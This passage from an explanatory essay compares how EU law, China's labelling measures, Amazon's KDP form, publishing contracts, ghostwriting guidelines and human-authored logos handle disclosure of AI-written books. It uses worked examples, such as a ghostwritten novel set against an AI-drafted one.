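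The penalty therefore falls on writers who disclose their use of AI, while those who hide it are paid as if they had written every word. Unsurprisingly, Hart discloses her use of AI only when a platform makes her, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosures in the self-published novels they examined.

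## Disclosure rules, labels and human-authored marks

Few writers will volunteer an AI label, so some governments and shops require disclosure, while writers' organisations offer a logo to people who wrote their own books. To judge any of these schemes, it helps to ask who must tell whom, what triggers the duty, and how anyone would detect a false claim.

### The European Union's rule

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a labelling rule for text, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers people and organisations that use AI professionally to generate or alter text, then publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must tell readers that AI generated or altered the text, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

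An ordinary novel doesn't need a label under EU rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI-generated fantasy novels" among the texts outside the rule. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, interprets this as covering AI-generated fiction in general. Coral Hart could therefore sell all 371 of her recent novels in Paris without telling readers how she made them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but a court seems unlikely to decide that a romance informs the public on a matter of public interest.

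Non-fiction is different because the Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate. One of the Commission's examples of a text that needs a label is a self-published climate book, written by AI and sold on a shopping site, that nobody competent has reviewed.

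The exemption for reviewed text requires a reviewer who knows the subject to examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting the spelling or quickly approving another AI system's edits is not enough. A person or organisation must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers must be able to find their contact details easily. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

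A retired surgeon who has a model word his memoir, then checks the text and takes responsibility for it, could probably publish it in the EU without an AI label, even if the book counts as informing the public about medicine. He would lose the exemption if he then asked the model to liven up a chapter and didn't check the result.

So the exemption depends on whether somebody competent has checked the text and will take responsibility for it, not on whether readers would want to know who wrote it. The reviewer doesn't have to be independent. The Commission's examples of exempt text include AI-written sustainability reports reviewed by a company's own staff. If Wyeth had asked a model to write its articles on hormones and a qualified academic to check them, the articles might well have been exempt too.

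The duty falls on whoever decides to use the AI and how, including people outside the EU who intend readers there to see the text. A shop that only sells the book has no duty to label it. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may make. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses it is whichever is lower. If an authority treated a self-publisher with a turnover of €40,000 as a small business, the most she could pay would be:

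€40,000 × 0.03 = €1,200

She might reasonably decide to take the risk. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that much will depend on how the authorities interpret the rules.

### What the European code adds

Publishers that have to label text can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. According to the code, signing creates no new duties but makes it easier for organisations to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from the authorities.

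Signatories agree to use an icon containing the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. They can put it above the text, near the headline, or among the publication details at the front. The optional EU icon comes in versions that add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests noticed and understood the icon better with a word added.

To rely on the exemption for reviewed text, organisations must set up a review policy, identify the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use for checking. They don't have to record each review, so an inspector might find a good policy and still not know whether anybody had read a particular book. Media companies that already follow professional editorial standards can use their existing procedures.

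A label's placement affects whether and when readers see it. Alloy Entertainment's name was on the copyright page of *Opal Mehta*, and hardly anyone noticed it. The Commission says that a label people can easily overlook doesn't count, so a tiny notice among the publication details might not count either. Even a prominent notice at the start of an ebook could come too late for a buyer who skipped the free sample.

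By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the labelling section, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Lithuanian news sites, advertising agencies and Lufthansa, but neither Amazon nor any of the biggest trade publishers. This may not matter much, because a large publisher whose editors already check its non-fiction can rely on the exemption and won't often need the icon.

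A separate rule, Article 50(2), requires companies that make AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems generate, whether or not it is fiction. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the likely method is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that sign the code must also offer a tool for finding the marks, normally free of charge.

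Readers won't see these watermarks, but publishers may soon be able to check manuscripts for them. Finding one would be better evidence of AI use than a detector's result based on style, though neither would show who used the model. A missing watermark would prove little, since heavy rewriting can destroy it and some models don't add one.

### China's wider rule

China requires labels on far more text. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, contain no exemption for fiction or for text that an editor has reviewed. They divide the work among three parties:

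1. The company running the AI service adds a visible label to many kinds of output, including text from writing tools, and an invisible one to the file's metadata.
2. A person who posts the output online must declare it, using a tool that the platform provides.
3. The platform checks the metadata and tells the public what it has found.

The platform must word its notice according to the evidence. If the metadata confirm that AI made the content, the notice says so. If only the user has declared it, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If the user has declared nothing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

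A Chinese web novelist therefore has to declare any model-drafted chapters they post, though a European web novelist does not. The Chinese measures cover printed novels less clearly, because they mainly concern online services.

This system depends less on the writer's honesty because the platform looks for evidence itself. Its three levels of certainty also show uncertainty better than a simple yes or no. But the platform will sometimes be wrong, as AI detectors are, and will then publicly mark an innocent writer's work as suspect. It also judges many works at once, whereas Hachette and the Goncourt academy dealt with one disputed novel at a time.

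A writer can also ask an AI service for text without the visible label. The service may agree if the writer accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months. These records could help settle a dispute when an author denies using AI, since most publishers have no comparable evidence.

### Amazon's form

Amazon's rule is the one that matters in practice for most self-published novelists in Europe and America. According to ScribeCount's *KDP AI Content Policy*, authors who upload a manuscript to Kindle Direct Publishing answer three questions, about text, images and translations. They must answer separately for each format, so a novel sold as an ebook and a paperback needs two sets of answers.

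The questions cover AI-generated material but not AI-assisted work. A novelist who wrote the text herself but generated the cover with AI should therefore answer yes for images and no for text.

Amazon does not show the answers to buyers. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026* says that Amazon keeps them for its own records and puts no AI notice on the product page. Inkfluence AI sells tools to people who write with AI, and assures them that disclosure won't measurably hurt their sales. The company is probably right, because buyers don't see the disclosure.

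The Authors Guild's *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content* called the policy a welcome first step when Amazon introduced it in 2023. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the policy page with the current version and found that the AI section had not changed since 20 September 2023. A newsletter had reported in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened its AI rules, but it did not link to an Amazon page. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, but anyone can repeat its comparison.

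What did change in 2026, according to Entangled Text, was the number of books an author can publish. The new cap is two titles a week in each format. This conflicts with the limit of three a day that Rogelberg reported in September. If the weekly cap is right, it matters a lot to Hart, who has averaged:

371 books ÷ 87 weeks ≈ 4.3 a week

She would have to slow down, publish some of her books elsewhere or get an exception. A cap is much easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, because Amazon can count uploads without knowing who wrote the books. It limits people who upload books in bulk, but doesn't help a buyer find out whether a particular novel was drafted by AI.

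Checking the answers about AI is harder. Amazon KDP says it enforces its guidelines with machine learning, other automated tools and human reviewers. It can ask for more information before a book goes on sale and remove a book that breaks the rules, and authors can appeal. The guidelines do not explain how a reviewer would prove that an author had lied about using a model.

The same guidelines are stricter about translators. A translated book must credit its translator in the contributor field, or list the translator as "Anonymous" if nobody knows the name. Amazon evidently thinks buyers should know about translators, but it has no such rule for ghostwriters, even though the form already has a field where they could be named.

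### Contracts

A publisher can write its own disclosure rule into a contract. The author may have to tell an agent and then the publisher about any AI use, or promise not to use AI for the text at all. Publishers want to know partly because copyright may not protect the machine-written parts. If the author breaks the promise, the publisher may be able to cancel the book, depending on the terms. Readers are not parties to the contract and normally don't see it.

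The wording of a ban on AI matters, as it did in the dispute between Boréal and Orélien. A clause against "using AI" could apply to a novelist who checked a date with a search engine, while a ban on AI text doesn't settle whether the plot can come from a model.

Contracts can bind the publisher too. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) describes a case in which two contractual bans on AI failed. One was in the publisher Tor's contract with Ilona Andrews, the joint pen name of a married couple who write fantasy. The other was in Tor's contract for the cover art of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*. The cover contained AI-generated art anyway. Two artists pointed it out in Instagram comments, and Tor confirmed it and withdrew the cover.

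The clauses made it easy to decide what to do once everyone knew the facts, but they didn't help anyone discover them. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files behind all commissioned art, which are useful for the same reason as a novelist's drafts.

### What ghostwriters tell their clients

A ghostwriter's client can promise a publisher in good faith that her book contains no AI text, and be wrong because the ghostwriter used a model. Gotham Ghostwriters, an American agency, brought together a group of writers and editors to draft *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), which is meant to prevent such mistakes.

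The ghostwriter should tell both the client and the publisher how she uses AI. She can use a list of 21 tick-boxes, ordered roughly from the uses least likely to bother a client to the most likely. The list starts with transcribing interviews and checking spelling, and ends with generating text that nobody will revise, with a warning that the writer may not be able to protect that text by copyright.

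The drafters chose tick-boxes over a simple ban because a writer can't avoid AI entirely when it is built into grammar checkers and web searches. The client should disclose any AI-generated notes and, before work begins, agree on rules with the writer and pass on the publisher's requirements.

The guidelines are voluntary and provide no way to check the answers. They state that AI detectors are often inaccurate and that technology is no substitute for trust. But they hold the writer and client jointly responsible for accuracy and originality, which would have made it harder for David Agus to blame Kristin Loberg for the plagiarism in his books.

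The guidelines come closest to informing readers by asking ghostwriters to post their AI uses on their own websites. A reader could look there only if she already knew that the book had a ghostwriter and who it was.

### Logos for human writing

Human-authored marks let people advertise that they wrote without AI-generated text, instead of requiring others to disclose that they used it. The Authors Guild launched its mark in early 2025. Publishers Weekly reports that an author or publisher registers the book in a public database and can then print the mark on it. The Guild said at the launch that authors could still qualify if they had used AI for research or spell-checking.

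Britain's Society of Authors followed in March 2026 with a logo that authors and publishers can download. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, quotes the society's rule that writers may use AI for "any purposes other than generating text". Under this rule, a model can invent the plot as long as a person writes the sentences. The Writers' Union of Canada also has a mark for human-written books.

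The British and American marks depend mainly on the author's word. The organisations behind them can't fine anybody. Their main power comes from owning the logos, which lets them withdraw permission from a writer who lied and sue anyone who keeps using a logo without permission. A false mark might also break Amazon's rule against misleading descriptions if the author repeats the claim on the product page.

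Books By People, a British organisation that works with publishers, asks for more evidence. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes the process. A publisher answers a questionnaire about its AI policies, becomes a member and registers each title. Books By People then reviews accounts of how the book came about, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". A book that passes gets a mark with a QR code that links to a public directory, and the publisher can include the result in the data it sends to shops.

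This review should catch more careless liars than a downloadable logo does. But Books By People calls the review short and the certification "quick to complete", and a short review is unlikely to catch a careful liar. Even eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country* didn't settle the question of AI authorship for Sara O'Keefe.

A ghostwritten book seems to qualify for all of these marks on a plain reading of their tests. The Guild's mark indicates whether a human wrote the text, and a ghostwriter is human. The Society of Authors asks whether a model generated the text. Books By People might pose a problem, since the ghostwriter would be the one who has the drafts and can explain how the book came about. She might have to reveal herself to the certifier, which her contract may forbid.

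### Two versions of one novel

A television presenter who has worked out the plot and characters of a fantasy novel could pay a ghostwriter to draft the whole book without AI, or she could have a model draft it from the same outline. In either case, she would then revise the draft lightly, the same editor would work on it, and only her name would go on the cover.

| Scheme | Drafted by a ghostwriter | Drafted by AI |
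|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | No label | No label, because it is fiction |
| China's measures, if she posts it online | No label | A label that readers can see |
| Amazon's form, if she publishes it herself | Nothing to report | She must tell Amazon, which doesn't tell buyers |
| A publishing contract that bans AI text | No breach of the AI clause | Breach |
| Gotham's guidelines | The ghostwriter tells the presenter and publisher about any AI use | They don't apply, as there is no ghostwriter |
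| Authors Guild mark | Probably qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
| Society of Authors mark | Probably qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
| Books By People mark | Probably qualifies, if the ghostwriter supplies the evidence | Doesn't qualify |

The Chinese rule is the only one under which readers would be told directly that a model drafted the second version. No scheme in the table would reveal the first version's ghostwriter to them, though a medical journal's editors would at least want a hired writer thanked by name.

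When a ghostwritten book carries a "Human Authored" mark next to the presenter's name, readers will naturally assume that the presenter wrote it. The mark is accurate, but it makes them more confident of something false. The notice in V. C. Andrews's posthumous novels and Wyeth's acknowledgement of its grant had much the same effect. The organisations that issue the marks could fix this by requiring marked books to name everyone who wrote a substantial part of the text.

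The result changes if the ghostwriter secretly has a model write the draft. The presenter will then tell Amazon, wrongly but in good faith, that the text is not AI-generated, and she may also put a human-authored mark on the cover. Gotham's guidelines are the only scheme here under which the ghostwriter is specifically asked about AI use.

If the book is a guide to treating an illness through diet, the EU's rule also applies. The AI-drafted version would need a label unless someone with relevant knowledge had checked it and someone held editorial responsibility. The ghostwritten version would need neither a label nor a reviewer, even if the ghostwriter knew nothing about nutrition. A reader with the illness might think the lack of a required check on the ghostwritten version was just as serious as the lack of a label.

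### Objections to AI labels

The most common practical complaint about labels is that the disclosure penalty falls on honest writers. A compulsory rule helps only if dishonest writers face a real chance of getting caught, and most currently don't. Watermarks could make detection more likely, at least for writers who use the big commercial models and don't rewrite much. Until detection improves, a compulsory label would mostly burden people who follow the rules.

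A second complaint is that the same label covers very different books. "AI modified" might mean that a model rewrote two paragraphs or two hundred pages. More detail would help, but book buyers are unlikely to read 21 tick-boxes. A short label for the buyer, with the details inside the book, seems a fair compromise. The European code encourages something similar, with an icon that leads to further information.

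Others object that knowing a text's origin doesn't show whether it is good or accurate. This is true, and the European code accepts that its labels are not about trustworthiness. But readers still want the right name on a cover, even though a name doesn't guarantee quality. The objection is stronger against using a label as a safety measure. A careful AI-drafted gardening guide may be better than one by a hurried person, and the gardener most needs somebody to have checked which plants are poisonous.

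Another complaint is that it seems unfair to make the presenter disclose a model when she can hide a ghostwriter who did the same job. Ghostwriters can reveal their involvement and they write more slowly than models, but these differences justify stricter rules for models only if they affect the reader. Someone who bought the book because she admired the presenter's prose has been misled equally in both cases, which is a reason to disclose the ghostwriter too.

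### Objections to human-authored marks

Waring finds it "deeply disturbing" that a book can carry the Society of Authors mark when AI helped to plan it. A reader who values a novel mainly for its plot might agree. But a stricter mark would be harder to check, because a plot suggested by a chatbot leaves no trace in sentences that a person wrote. It would also exclude many ordinary writers. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that a third of the novelists in its survey used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. It would be better for the logo to make clear that it refers to the text, since "human authored" suggests more than that.

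The mark gives readers who don't want AI text something to look for. Waring also complains that it doesn't stop anyone publishing AI-written books, but it was never meant to, and readers who enjoy Hart's novels can still buy them.

A more serious worry is that people will lie. Books By People raises this about its rivals, which it calls "trust-based labels". An unchecked logo still has some value, because it gives misled readers a definite statement to point to, as the word "memoir" did for James Frey's readers. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

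The marks may also harm honest writers who don't use them. Suppose a shop sells 100 new thrillers, 80 written by people and 20 by AI models. Half of the human-written books carry a mark, and two of the AI-written books falsely carry one too.

AI share of marked books: 2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%

AI share of unmarked books: 18 ÷ 58 ≈ 31%

The mark is useful to shoppers because it cuts their chance of picking an AI-written thriller from 20 per cent to about 5. But the 40 human writers without a mark now look more suspicious, though they have done nothing wrong. They may not have heard of the scheme, or may think novelists shouldn't need certification. The more writers join, the worse this gets for those who don't, so the marks ought to be cheap and open to people without a publisher. The downloadable logo suits self-published writers better than a scheme built around publisher memberships, even though the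 membership scheme requires better proof.
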